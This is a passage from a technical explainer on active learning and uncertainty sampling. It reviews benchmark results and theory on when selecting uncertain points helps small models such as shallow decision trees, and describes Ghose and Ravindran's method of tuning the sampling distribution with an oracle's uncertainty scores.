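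Other work fits the same pattern. Mussmann and Liang quote Yang and Loog's earlier benchmark of logistic regression, in which random sampling was not the best method on the less noisy datasets. They also cite Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiments with neural networks on three image collections, where the saving in labels was sixfold at 1% error, twofold at 10%, and nothing at 35%. Dasgupta's survey gives a similar limit for learners in general. When the best available classifier has error *ν* and the learner has to come very close to it, the number of random labels required grows in proportion to *ν*, while the number of chosen labels sometimes has to grow at least as fast as *ν*². No method can then count on a saving greater than the order of 1/*ν*.

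Mussmann and Liang advise running a small pilot study, or labeling at random at first, and switching to uncertain points if the error drops below about 10%. This is discouraging for small readable models, which tend to have higher errors. If the formula carried over to a shallow tree with 20% error, the saving would be a factor of 1.25 to 2.5. But the formula assumes that the model is correct near its boundary, which is unlikely for a tree.

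### More features than labels

When there are too many features, uncertainty sampling can do worse than random sampling even if the error rate is low. Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2022), in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, proved this for logistic regression trained on points near the boundary, even when the labels contain no noise. A poor starting model can't be the cause, because they let the sampler rank points by their distance from the true boundary, which no real learner knows.

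In their setting, one coordinate decides the label and the other *d* − 1 coordinates are random noise. The number of labels *n* is much smaller than *d*, many unlabelled points lie close to the boundary, and only a small share of the labels go to random points. With so few labels, many linear boundaries separate the training points perfectly, and logistic regression converges to the one with the widest gap between the classes.

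Whether this boundary points in the right direction depends on two quantities. Averaging *n* points cancels some of the noise in the irrelevant coordinates but leaves a vector of length √((*d* − 1)/*n*). The signal is the training points' average distance from the true boundary, *m*. Roughly speaking, the bounds on the error increase with

√((*d* − 1)/*n*) / *m*

With 1,000 features and 100 labels, the numerator is about 3.2. The ratio is 2.4 if random points lie 1.3 units from the boundary on average, but 32 if the chosen points lie 0.1 units away. At 32, the fitted boundary depends almost entirely on noise. Near the boundary, the one coordinate that matters is close to zero, so those points carry almost no information about which coordinate it is.

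Țifrea and colleagues ran experiments on 15 real datasets with more than 100 features, after removing every training point that a linear classifier got wrong. Each run started with six random labels and collected up to a quarter as many labels as there were features. On most datasets, random sampling was more likely to outperform uncertainty sampling over a wide range of budgets. On nine of the 15, uncertainty sampling's largest gains over random sampling were typically smaller than its largest losses. Uncertainty sampling usually did better once the budget was large enough. It also improved considerably when they deleted the quarter or half of the points closest to the boundary, as the theory predicts.

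Mixing in random points, which fixed the single-split loan tree in the earlier example, didn't solve this problem. Random sampling alone still did better for a large share of budgets. Using a better model to select points wouldn't help either. An accurate oracle would rank points in close to the same order as the best available boundary, and selecting by that boundary did consistently worse than letting the learner use its own.

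The two sets of results don't conflict, because Mussmann and Liang had at least ten labels per feature, whereas Țifrea and colleagues had at least four features per label. A lender with 10,000 labelled loans and 50 features is well inside the first range. A hospital with 200 diagnoses and 1,000 measurements per scan is in the second, and would probably do better to label scans at random.

### One model choosing for another

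In the basic loop, the same model ranks the points and learns from them. In *Heterogeneous Uncertainty Sampling for Supervised Learning* (1994), Lewis and Catlett used separate models for these two tasks because they wanted to end up with a set of if-then rules, which people can read and which convert directly into database queries. C4.5, the program that learned the rules, was far too slow to retrain hundreds of times. It also needed a value for every word in every title, which would have taken more than 40 gigabytes for the 319,463 training titles and 67,331 distinct words.

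Lewis and Catlett therefore chose the titles with a probabilistic classifier that needed little compute, and trained C4.5 only on the finished sample. They used Lewis and Gale's data and sampling loop, with ten runs for each category. They then compared rules trained on the resulting 999 titles with rules trained on random samples of 1,000 and 10,000 titles, to which they had added the same three starting members of the category.

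The chosen sample contained far more members of the rare category than the original data did. The selecting classifier coped with this, but Lewis and Catlett expected any other type of model to predict the rare category too often. To counteract this, they modified C4.5 to treat a false positive as *L* times as costly as a false negative. A rule-builder that minimizes this cost predicts membership only when

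*p* > *L*/(*L* + 1)

where *p* is the estimated probability of membership. With *L* = 1 the threshold is the usual 50%, and with *L* = 5 it is 83%. They applied the same ratio when pruning the rules. The correction is cruder than importance weighting, since it depends only on the class and not on how often the sampler picked each kind of title.

When *L* was 3 or more, rules learned from 999 chosen titles were about as accurate as, or more accurate than, those learned from 10,000 random ones. At *L* = 5 the advantage was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03). The table gives the percentage of test titles misclassified in five of the categories.

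| Category | Rejecting every title | Rules, 10,000 random titles | Rules, 999 chosen titles | Selecting classifier, 999 chosen titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box office | 0.081 | 0.061 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| Bonds | 0.115 | 0.076 | 0.064 | 0.069 |
| Nielsens | 0.167 | 0.107 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| Quayle | 0.256 | 0.143 | 0.161 | 0.222 |
| Hostages | 0.439 | 0.466 | 0.415 | 0.360 |

The error rates are tiny because nearly every title is a non-member, so rejecting every title already scores well. The number of members missed is more informative. Of the 60 bond stories in the test set, the rules from the chosen titles missed about 30 and those from the random titles about 35. In one of the ten categories, neither sample produced useful rules. The chosen titles did better in eight of the other nine, all except Quayle.

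Lewis and Catlett chose *L* = 5 after seeing how each value performed on the test titles. Values from 3 to 20 all gave good results, so the exact choice mattered little and making it on the test data is not much of a worry.

They also found signs that choosing samples with one model to train another had a drawback. The rules were significantly more accurate than the probabilistic classifier when trained on random samples, but their advantage was too small to be significant on samples chosen using the classifier's own uncertainty. Choosing titles using the rules' uncertainty instead might have made the rules more accurate, but the researchers lacked the resources to test this.

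### Does the selecting model have to match?

Benchmarks disagreed about how well uncertainty sampling works, in large part because the model used to choose the points was not always the model being trained. Yang and Loog found that uncertainty sampling performed best on most datasets when logistic regression was used for both. A later benchmark by Zhan and colleagues ranked it below a more elaborate method. Lu, Li and Lin (2023), in *Re-Benchmarking Pool-Based Active Learning for Binary Classification*, examined the code and found that the later benchmark had used logistic regression to choose points for a support vector machine (SVM). Logistic regression draws a straight boundary, while this type of SVM can draw a curved one, so the points closest to one boundary were often far from the other.

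Lu and colleagues reran the comparison on 26 two-class datasets with 17 methods of choosing points. Each run began with 20 random labels and continued until the pool was empty, and the score was the SVM's average accuracy over the run. When the same SVM was also used to choose the points, uncertainty sampling had the highest score on 18 of the 26 datasets, but its gains over random sampling were small. On a heart disease dataset the score rose from 80.5% to 81.6%, and on a tic-tac-toe dataset the difference was 0.02 percentage points. Averaging over the run shrinks the differences, because every method ends with the same labels.

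Using one type of model to choose points for another could hurt results much more than using the same type helped. On the Banana dataset, an SVM scored 89.3% when trained on randomly sampled points but 80.5% when logistic regression chose them, the lowest score of all the methods.

Lu and colleagues then tried every pairing of logistic regression, an SVM and a random forest, and matched pairs did better on 22 of the datasets. On the others, some mismatched pairs did slightly better, perhaps because using a second model made the sample more varied. In some of the mismatched pairs, a flexible model selected points for a simple one, as an oracle does for a surrogate. But the flexible model in the benchmark had learned only from the labels bought so far, while the lender's oracle has learned from all 10,000 loans, so its scores are based on much more data. The benchmark is therefore a reason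 to be cautious about selecting points with the oracle, but it doesn't show that doing so would work badly.

Lewis and Catlett probably did so well with two very different models because their categories were so rare. A random sample of 1,000 titles would contain between one and five members, so any selecting model that finds more of them will help the model trained next. When both classes are common, this advantage disappears. The remaining task is to locate the boundary exactly, and two different models are likely to disagree about where it is.

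The alternatives also did poorly in the benchmark, where ten of the 17 methods had no significant advantage over random sampling on most datasets. Dasgupta and Hsu's clustering approach was one of the ten, and it failed to beat random sampling on more than 80% of the datasets. Protecting against sampling bias seems to do more harm than good on typical data of this kind.

Newer benchmarks mostly support simple uncertainty sampling, at least for tabular data. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Benchmark that Rediscovers and Affirms the Edge of Uncertainty Sampling*, extended the earlier comparison and again found that uncertainty sampling had an edge. *Is margin all you need?* tested deep neural networks on 69 tabular datasets and found that margin uncertainty matched or beat every other method in a wide range of settings. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* found that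 margin uncertainty also does very well on text but less well on images, where least confidence works best. It also found that three to five repetitions are too few for consistent results, which casts some doubt on any small study that reports a best method.

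## Label noise, lack of knowledge and the size of the sample

Uncertainty sampling treats all uncertain points alike, although a prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Suppose an oracle gives a loan a 50% chance of default. It may have trained on 200 similar loans, of which 100 defaulted, or on only two, of which one defaulted. Margin uncertainty is 1 in both cases. With 200 loans, the uncertainty is mostly *label noise*, which remains however much data the lender gathers, because loans that look the same turn out differently. With two loans, it is mostly *lack of knowledge*, which more data would remove. Researchers often call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

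### Separating the two

A single probability can't show which kind is present. The usual approach is to consult several models that all fit the data reasonably well, such as the individual trees in a random forest, and see whether they agree. Entropy then splits exactly into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the separate predictions + mutual information

The average entropy measures label noise. The mutual information measures how much the point's label would reveal about which model is right, so it represents lack of knowledge. In the table below, two equally plausible models give a probability of default for each of two loans. Entropies are in bits.

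| | Model A | Model B | Total entropy | Label noise | Lack of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Loan 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Both models give loan 1 a 50% chance of default, so its outcome would favour neither of them. If loan 2 defaults, the probability that model A is correct rises from 50% to 95%. However, the split between label noise and lack of knowledge depends on which models are compared. If they all share a mistaken assumption, they will agree and the lack of knowledge will appear to be zero.

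Nguyen and colleagues use a different pair of measures. They rate each possible model's plausibility by dividing its likelihood on the training data by that of the best-fitting model. The support for a class is high only if some plausible model clearly favours it. To calculate it, they take the smaller of two numbers for each model, its plausibility and the lead it gives that class over the other, and then find the highest result among all the models. With two classes:

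- lack of knowledge = the smaller of the two supports
- label noise = 1 − the larger of the two supports

When a decision tree's leaf contains one default and one repayment, these formulas give 0.62 for lack of knowledge and 0.38 for label noise. With 100 of each, they give 0.14 and 0.86.

### Which kind selects better points

A sampler that doesn't distinguish label noise from lack of knowledge can keep returning to a point where more labels no longer help. Nguyen and colleagues show this with naive Bayes, a classifier that combines the overall frequency of each class with the frequency of each feature within it. Their example has two yes-or-no features and an unlimited supply of points. At one of the four possible inputs, the classes are split about 40 to 60. This input is the most uncertain, so the sampler eventually requests labels there repeatedly. The repeated labels distort the classifier's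 frequencies. At another input, its probability for the correct class drops from 0.63 to 0.45, which makes its prediction wrong.

They ran the query loop on ten two-class datasets of 197 to 4,601 points to find out which kind of uncertainty is better for choosing points to label. In each run, they started with labels for a random 10% of the points, set aside another 10% for testing, and queried the remaining labels in batches until they had them all. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the accuracy. Besides their own two measures, they tried entropy, random selection and *credal uncertainty*, which is high when plausible models differ on which class is more probable. Credal uncertainty ranks points in much the same order as lack of knowledge does.

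The results depended on the type of model:

- **Parzen windows**, which predict from the labelled points within a fixed distance, did best with lack of knowledge and worst with label noise. Entropy and random selection came in between. The gain over entropy was modest but consistent.
- **Decision trees** gave a similar order, but entropy did worse and lack of knowledge had a larger advantage.
- **Logistic regression** did about equally well with lack of knowledge, label noise and entropy, and all three clearly beat random selection.

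Nguyen and colleagues think logistic regression behaved differently because it assumes a straight boundary. The boundary settles after a few labels, whether or not a straight line fits the data, and all three measures then select points close to it. The researchers also tried two scores from earlier work that add up each feature's evidence for either class, but these showed no consistent pattern.

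This explanation suggests that separating label noise from lack of knowledge matters less for small models, and a further test on two of the datasets supports this. The researchers capped the depth of the trees at 2, 3, 5 or 10. As the trees got deeper, sampling by lack of knowledge did better relative to entropy, and sampling by label noise did worse. Separating the two therefore helps least when the tree is shallow enough for a person to read.

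The lender's situation also differs from these experiments, in which each model ranked points by its own uncertainty. An oracle may have learned exactly how a group of loans behaves, so its lack of knowledge there is zero, while a tree with five questions is too small to represent that behavior. The tree could still benefit from training on those loans. Label noise is the more direct concern for the lender because it can fill the sample with loans on which no tree could do well, as it did in the single-split example.

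### Information about irrelevant points

Some uncertainty may not be worth removing, even if more data would remove it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that lack of knowledge tends to be highest where data are sparse, and few future cases will fall there. A small improvement where data are dense may therefore help more than a large one where they are sparse. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) similarly objects to methods that seek information about a model's parameters, because they ignore the inputs on which the model will have to make predictions.

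*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example. A flexible model has to predict a curve between 0 and 1, but the learner measures the curve at *M*, 2*M*, 3*M* and so on up to *M*². As *M* grows, the measurements provide unlimited information about the whole curve but almost none about the part between 0 and 1. These measurements would still have very high BALD scores, which are the mutual information between a label and the model.

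Their alternative is the *expected predictive information gain*, or EPIG. It measures how much a candidate's label is likely to reduce uncertainty about the label *y*\* of a random future input *x*\*:

EPIG(*x*) = average over *x*\* and *y* of [entropy of *y*\* before learning *y* − entropy of *y*\* after learning *y*]

Here *y* is the unknown label of the candidate *x*, and the current model supplies the probability of each possible *y*. Suppose 1% of future loans are in a foreign currency and the rest are ordinary. The plausible models disagree strongly about foreign-currency loans and mildly about ordinary ones, and the two disagreements are unrelated. If all loans of each kind are alike, the scores in bits are:

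| Candidate | Probability of default, depending on the model | BALD | EPIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-currency loan | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Ordinary loan | 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.095 |

BALD favours the foreign-currency loan, but the ordinary loan's label is worth about 17 times as much for predicting future loans.

In a two-dimensional test with 100,000 unlabelled points and a budget of 50 labels, BALD did much worse than random selection, and EPIG did well. BALD did worse with larger pools because they contained more unusual points for it to choose. With random forests and neural networks on three standard datasets, EPIG matched or beat BALD. Its advantage was largest when the task was to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. It also beat plain entropy on the digit images. EPIG still did well when Bickford Smith and colleagues drew its target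 inputs from the pool, so these gains did not require special knowledge of the future inputs.

*When, Where, How* (2026) adapts the idea to tabular foundation models, large pretrained networks that take a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. In principle, this makes the score simple to calculate by adding the candidate to the table with each possible label in turn and checking how the predictions for the target rows change. The score is zero exactly when no possible label would change those predictions.

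For a surrogate, the principle behind EPIG is more useful than its formula. EPIG measures the gain to the model that does the scoring, so an oracle's EPIG measures what the oracle would learn from a label, not what a five-question tree would. The lender can still apply the principle by judging each training sample by how well the tree trained on it performs on held-out loans in their original mix.

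### Easy points first, hard points later

Which points help most also depends on how many the learner will have. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, explain this by dividing the data into an easy region and a hard one, each with its own learner. In their main example, 80% of the data are easy, and the hard region needs ten times as many examples to reach the same error. With *m*₁ easy and *m*₂ hard examples, the total error is

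0.8*e*^(−*m*₁) + 0.2*e*^(−0.1*m*₂)

Under random sampling, 80% of the *m* examples are easy. One more easy example then reduces the error at a rate of 0.8*e*^(−0.8*m*), and one more hard example at a rate of 0.02*e*^(−0.02*m*). Easy examples are much more useful at *m* = 1, where these rates are 0.36 and 0.02, but hard examples become more useful after about *m* = 4.7. At *m* = 10, the rates are 0.0003 and 0.016. Real learners need far more examples than this, but easy examples still help most until the learner has mastered the easy region. Hacohen and colleagues proved, under some technical conditions, that this holds for a pair of linear classifiers when a line can separate the classes in each region.

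They tested the idea on deep networks that classify images, with a method called TypiClust. It clusters the unlabelled images using features from a network trained without labels, then requests a label for the most typical image in each of the largest clusters without labels. An image is typical if its average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours is small. With only ten labels for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network that also learned from the unlabelled images reached 93.2% accuracy, an improvement of 39.4% over random selection. The standard methods, including margin uncertainty, did no better than random selection with so few labels.

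With only a few dozen labels, margin uncertainty can fail even when the margins come from a well-trained network. Hacohen and colleagues trained an oracle on all of CIFAR-10 and used its margins to choose images for a new network, starting from ten labels and adding ten at a time. Choosing the images with the smallest oracle margins worked even worse than using the new network's own margins, which are unreliable with so few labels. They attribute this to unreliable scores making the selection closer to random. Supervised uncertainty sampling is almost the same procedure, so the result is a clear warning against using it with very small samples. But the new model was a deep network, which needs many more examples than a shallow tree does.

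The switch does not occur at a fixed number of labels, so *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes SelectAL, which tests whether the current budget counts as low or high before choosing between typical and atypical points. Its decisions stayed the same when the researchers substituted other strategies for selecting each kind of point.

The same switch appears when the labels are already available, as they are for the lender. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) analysed a linear classifier trained on only a fraction of its data, with noiseless labels. Keeping the easiest examples, which lie far from the boundary, worked best when there were few examples per weight, and keeping the hardest worked best when there were many. They reason that easy examples give a rough idea of the boundary and hard ones add detail, which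 is of little use without the rough idea. A medium-sized image network trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same change.

The less accurate the model that ranked the examples, the less data was worth discarding. If that model's boundary was 10 degrees away from the true one, keeping less than 24% of the examples brought no benefit, even when data was plentiful. At 20 degrees the limit was 46%. The savings were smaller in practice: on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, only a few of the ranking methods that Sorscher and colleagues tested could match training on the full data, and they needed about 80% of it. All the methods also made the class sizes more unequal, which hurt accuracy until the researchers partly rebalanced the classes.

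### Selection for logistic regression

Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, study a case closer to the lender's, in which one model's uncertainty determines the training data for a simple model. They call the scoring model a surrogate, but it plays the part of the oracle. If the oracle gives a point a probability *p* of being positive, they select it with a probability proportional to

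[*p*(1 − *p*)]^*a*

up to a maximum of 1. With *a* = 0 the selection is random. A positive *a* favours uncertain points and a negative *a* favours certain ones. As *a* grows, the rule approaches taking only the most uncertain points.

The paper's main experiment trained logistic regression to detect cars in street photographs, using 34,345 training images and 2,048 features from a pretrained network. The oracle was trained on only 1,472 other images. Favouring uncertain images gave a lower error than training on all the images, as long as the sample included at least about 40% of the images. In that range, the value of *a* mattered little. Below about 30%, a mild preference (*a* = 0.5) did much better than a strong one (*a* = 2) or than taking only the most uncertain images. Favouring low-uncertainty images was always worse than random selection. These results come from selection without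 importance weights, which often did better than selection with them.

In simulations with less data, favouring low-uncertainty points generally worked better instead. These simulations had 6,870 points and 3,000 features, or about two points per feature. The result fits those of Sorscher and colleagues and the earlier finding that margin-based sampling performs poorly when features outnumber labels.

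A better oracle did not always select better data. An oracle trained on ten times as many images gave about the same results on the full pool, and when Kolossov and colleagues cut the pool to 3,434 images, the weaker oracle did better. A possible reason, based on their theory, is that an oracle's probabilities may be wrong, so it is safer to treat points as more uncertain than those probabilities imply, which spreads the selection more evenly.

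The theory also shows how label noise can make a smaller sample better than the full one. Suppose least squares is used to fit a line through the origin, *y* = *θx*, to data that are noisier in some places than in others. Under the theory's condition, leaving out a few points makes the estimate of *θ* more precise if their noise variance is more than twice the average noise variance, weighted by *x*². Noisy points carry some information about *θ*, but least squares gives them as much influence as clean ones. In a well-specified logistic regression with few features and plenty of data, leaving out points can't help in this way, because a point's noise and its information rise and fall together.

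For a linear probability model, this effect is a reason to avoid uncertain points. The variance of a yes-or-no label is *p*(1 − *p*), so the most uncertain points have the noisiest labels. But the effect concerns only sampling error, so with enough data the benefit of leaving out distant points, as in the four-point example, can outweigh it.

### What carries over to a small tree

Most of these findings about sample size come from deep networks or from linear models with hundreds or thousands of features. The logistic regression for detecting cars is a simple model, but it has 2,048 coefficients, too many for a person to interpret. Only the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues used trees with a depth limit, and they did not vary the size of the pool or use a separate oracle.

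Like the single-split tree, a tree with five questions may need easy loans in its sample even when the lender has plenty of data. The lender's 10,000 records with 50 features provide 200 records per feature, and that amount of data alone would favour uncertain loans. However, the theories of Hacohen and Sorscher assume that the learner can eventually get everything right. Hacohen's model also has separate learners for the easy and hard regions, so extra hard examples never change its predictions for easy ones, whereas a five-question tree has to share its splits between the regions.

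How strongly to favor uncertain points therefore depends on the label noise, the number of points and the size of the model. No formula yet combines all three, so Kolossov and colleagues tried seven values of *a*, from −2 to 2, and chose among them by their error on 3,665 separate validation images.

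## Learning how often to draw each level of uncertainty

Kolossov and colleagues tuned a single number that set how strongly their samples favoured uncertain points. Ghose and Ravindran tune the whole sampling distribution, so a sample can favour uncertain loans, certain loans, or both. Their method draws a thousand or more different samples from the lender's records, trains a small tree on each, and keeps the tree that performs best on held-out loans in their original mix.

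Such a search is practical only if a few numbers can describe each sample. Giving every loan its own probability would take thousands of numbers. Describing how the sample spreads across the features takes fewer, but still too many. *Interpretability with Accurate Small Models* outlines a version with four numbers per feature plus one more, or 201 for a lender with 50 features. It worked on toy datasets but was too slow for most real ones. The methods that proved practical instead arrange the data along a single scale, which is depth in a decision tree in the earlier method and the oracle's uncertainty in the later one.

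### Density trees

A decision tree divides the data into boxes with sides parallel to the axes. One large box can cover a region that contains a single class, but a slanted or curved boundary needs many small boxes arranged like a staircase. Small boxes therefore tend to mark class boundaries. *Interpretability with Accurate Small Models* samples near these boundaries using a *density tree*, a decision tree of unlimited size in which smaller boxes are more likely to supply training points.

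A box's probability is inversely proportional to the length of its diagonal. Using volume would exaggerate the differences, because halving every side of a box with 50 features divides its volume by about 10¹⁵ but only halves its diagonal. A tuned smoothing parameter can make the probabilities more even.

For each point, the method draws a depth in the tree at random and then a box at that depth, and it learns which depths to favour. The root is a single box that contains everything, so drawing from it reproduces the original data. The upper levels separate the largest regions, and the lower levels add detail. Drawing only from the smallest boxes, at the bottom level, would concentrate the sample on all the boundaries, large and small, although a small model can trace only a few.

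A boundary parallel to an axis needs only one cut, so no small boxes form along it. To avoid missing such boundaries, the method grows several trees on slightly slanted copies of the data and reverses the slant after sampling. If nearly all the points in a box belong to one class, the method creates a new point inside the box and labels it with that class. In mixed boxes, it draws real records.

The search adjusts eight numbers, regardless of how many features the data have. In tests on 13 datasets, with three runs each, the largest gain in a decision tree's macro F1 ranged from 0.8% on phishing websites to 181% on Connect Four positions. The learned distributions put much more weight on depths near the root or the leaves than on the middle levels. Useful samples therefore resembled the original data, concentrated on the boundaries, or mixed the two.

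### The search loop

Density trees can find boundaries only with a particular kind of tree. Ghose and Ravindran later removed this restriction by replacing the boxes with an oracle's uncertainty scores. The new method works as follows:

1. Train and calibrate the oracle, then compute the margin uncertainty of every training point.
2. Flatten the scores, as explained below.
3. Choose values for seven parameters, which are the sample size, the uniform share *p*ₒ, and five numbers that describe a distribution over the scores.
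4. Draw a share *p*ₒ of the sample uniformly from the training data, and the rest according to the distribution over the scores.
5. Train a surrogate of the required size on this sample, using the true labels.
6. Measure its macro F1 on validation data with the original mix of points.
7. Go back to step 3 with new values until the budget of iterations runs out, then keep the surrogate with the best validation score.

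The oracle provides only one number per training point, and the loop doesn't use it after the first step. The lender can therefore use any type of oracle, including one it already has, and any type of surrogate.

The search can easily return to ordinary training by setting the uniform share, *p*ₒ, to 1, which draws every point uniformly from the original data. It starts at this setting, with a sample as large as the training set, so it has something close to the ordinary model as a reference.

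### A distribution that can take any shape

The distribution over the scores may need peaks in several places, for example at both ends of the range. Ghose and Ravindran build it from *Beta distributions*, which describe quantities between 0 and 1. At a score *u*, the density of a Beta distribution is proportional to

*u*^(*A* − 1) × (1 − *u*)^(*B* − 1)

The Beta distribution is flat when *A* and *B* are both 1. Raising *A* moves the weight toward high scores, and raising *B* moves it toward low ones. When both are large, the distribution has a narrow peak near *A*/(*A* + *B*). A mixture of enough Beta distributions can approximate any shape.

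In an ordinary mixture, every component has its own *A* and *B*, so each added component would give the search more parameters to set. A *Dirichlet process* avoids this by assigning the draws to components one at a time. After *i* draws, the next one starts a new component with probability *α*/(*α* + *i*). Otherwise it joins an existing component, most likely a large one. A very small *α* typically produces one or two components, and a large *α* produces hundreds.

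For each new component, the method draws *A* from a Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, and *B* from another with parameters *a*′ and *b*′. It multiplies both draws by 10,000 so that narrow peaks are possible. The five numbers *α*, *a*, *b*, *a*′ and *b*′ can therefore describe a mixture with any number of components. But they set only the general tendencies of the mixture, so two samples drawn with the same parameters can differ.

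Suppose the lender draws a sample of ten from five loans with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With *p*ₒ = 0.2, two of the draws are uniform. The Dirichlet process happens to split the other eight into a component of five draws, with *A* = 4 and *B* = 1, and a component of three draws, with *A* = 1 and *B* = 3.

In the component of five, each loan's probability is proportional to *u*³. For the least certain loan this gives 0.9³ / (0.1³ + 0.3³ + 0.5³ + 0.7³ + 0.9³), or about 0.6, so it should get about three of the five draws. In the component of three, the probabilities are proportional to (1 − *u*)², which favours the more certain loans. The table shows the expected number of copies of each loan.

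| Uncertainty score | From the component of five | From the component of three | From uniform draws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.4 |

The least certain loan has the most influence on the tree, but the most certain loan still appears about twice. Loans at both ends of the range appear more often than those in the middle. A rule that simply favoured uncertain loans could not produce this pattern.

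### Flattening the scores

Each loan has its own probability of being drawn, so the makeup of the sample also depends on how many loans share an uncertainty score. An accurate oracle is nearly certain about most loans, so thousands of scores can be close to 0, with only a few elsewhere. A slight change in the parameters may then replace one group of loans with a completely different one and make the validation score change abruptly, which makes good parameters harder to find.

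Ghose and Ravindran therefore spread the scores out before the search begins. They sort the scores into 20 groups of about equal size, then stretch or squeeze each group to fill one twentieth of the range from 0 to 1, without changing the order. With 6,000 training loans, the 300 least certain get scores between 0.95 and 1.

A small test with three trials suggests that flattening helps when the original scores are unevenly spread, as they are in Sensorless, a dataset for diagnosing faults in an electric motor. With the settings used in the main experiments, flattening raised the macro F1 of a linear model with one feature from 0.39 to 0.44 but slightly lowered it for models with two and three features. With a mixture limited to fewer components and broader peaks, flattening raised macro F1 at all three sizes, including from 0.41 to 0.59 for the three-feature model. It made less difference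 on a forest dataset whose scores were already evenly spread.

Flattening also partly protects against poor calibration, because the flattened scores depend mostly on the order of the original ones. It does not protect against errors that change the order.

### Finding good parameters

Ghose and Ravindran search for good parameter values with *Bayesian optimization*, which builds a statistical model of how the validation score depends on the parameters. It uses this model to choose which values to try next, balancing values that look promising against values about which little is known. It suits this search, which can't follow a slope toward better values because a tree doesn't change smoothly as its training sample changes. Each attempt is also slow, because it requires training a surrogate, and noisy, because the sample is random.

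To reduce the noise, Ghose and Ravindran draw three samples for each set of parameters and fit the surrogate three times on each. A search of 3,000 iterations therefore trains about 27,000 trees. Most searches took between one and six hours on shared machines. The lender would run the search only once, and the resulting tree is no slower to use than any other. Ghose and Ravindran point out that dropping the repetitions would make the search nine times as fast, but they did not test whether this would worsen the results.

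### Large gains for very small models

The main experiments used 13 public datasets with 2 to 26 classes. Ghose and Ravindran took 10,000 points from each and used 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The surrogates were decision trees of depth up to 15 and linear probability models with up to 15 terms. The oracles were gradient boosted models and random forests. Each search ran for 3,000 iterations for trees and 1,000 for linear models, and the results are averages over five runs.

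They report the relative gain in macro F1 over an ordinary surrogate of the same size:

gain = 100 × (tuned F1 − ordinary F1) / ordinary F1

The table shows the percentage gains on three of the datasets, with a gradient boosted model as the oracle. Size means depth for trees and the number of terms for linear models.

| Dataset and surrogate | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 5 | Size 10 | Size 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
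| Motor faults (Sensorless), linear | 221.5 | 259.3 | 94.4 | 52.0 | 60.9 |
| Capital letters, linear | 59.5 | 44.8 | 35.5 | 15.0 | 15.3 |
| Phishing websites, linear | 0.0 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Motor faults (Sensorless), tree | 0.0 | 47.0 | 22.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Capital letters, tree | 2.1 | 10.9 | 30.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Phishing websites, tree | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The 259% gain is the largest in this comparison, partly because the ordinary model was so poor. In the flattening test, the tuned two-term model for motor faults scored 0.53, which implies that the ordinary one scored about 0.15. The tuned model still makes many mistakes.

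Some ordinary models may have learned almost nothing. In the density tree experiments, the score of a boosted model with a single tree rose from 0.22 to 0.63 when classifying vehicles into three types from ground vibrations. A model that gives every vehicle the same label would also score 0.22 if that label were right half the time.

Typical gains are much smaller. Across the 13 datasets, with the boosted oracle, the median gain is 9.0% for linear models with five terms and 3.5% for trees of depth 5. The lender's tree has depth 5, so a gain of a few percent is more realistic than a dramatic one.

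The gains mostly fade as models grow, and they fade faster for trees than for linear models. One explanation is that adding a level to a tree can double its number of leaves, whereas adding a term to a linear model adds only one feature. Ghose and Ravindran tested this explanation within one model family, using boosted models of one to ten trees. The gains faded faster when the trees had a depth of 5 than when they had a depth of 2.

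The smallest trees do not always gain the most, however. A tree with one split can predict only two classes, so no training sample can make it good at recognizing 11 motor conditions. Its gain on that dataset is almost zero, and the gains peak at depth 3. On the dataset with 26 letters, they peak at depth 4.

The method can also make a model smaller without making it less accurate. In a task of identifying vehicles by sound, a tuned linear model with two terms was at least as accurate as an ordinary one with 12. Ghose and Ravindran summarize such reductions with an index that is 0 if no model can shrink and approaches 1 if every model can shrink almost to nothing. Linear models scored 0.57 and trees 0.17.

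The linear models are harder to read than their sizes suggest, though. The cap on terms applies to each class separately, so a "ten-term" model for the letters has 26 formulas of ten terms each, or 260 coefficients in all. A tree covers all the classes in one structure, so its depth is a better measure of how much a person must read.

### What the best samples contain

To see which levels of uncertainty helped, Ghose and Ravindran combined the distributions learned at different model sizes, giving more weight to sizes with larger gains. For most datasets, the combined distribution had peaks at both low and high uncertainty. This fits the earlier example of a single-split tree, which needed some ordinary loans in its sample.

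A peak can also appear because many points have that score. Ghose and Ravindran therefore divided each distribution by the share of training points at each level of uncertainty. The adjusted shapes for individual linear models varied widely. Some were concentrated almost entirely on uncertain points, but others were not, so a rule that always takes the least certain points would not suit every model. For trees, the combined and adjusted distributions covered the whole range, sometimes with slightly more weight on high uncertainty.

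The uniform share *p*ₒ rose toward 1 as trees became deeper, so large trees learned best from data close to the original, as expected from the earlier argument about model size. This pattern comes from the nine datasets on which the trees grew as deep as the best tree without a size limit.

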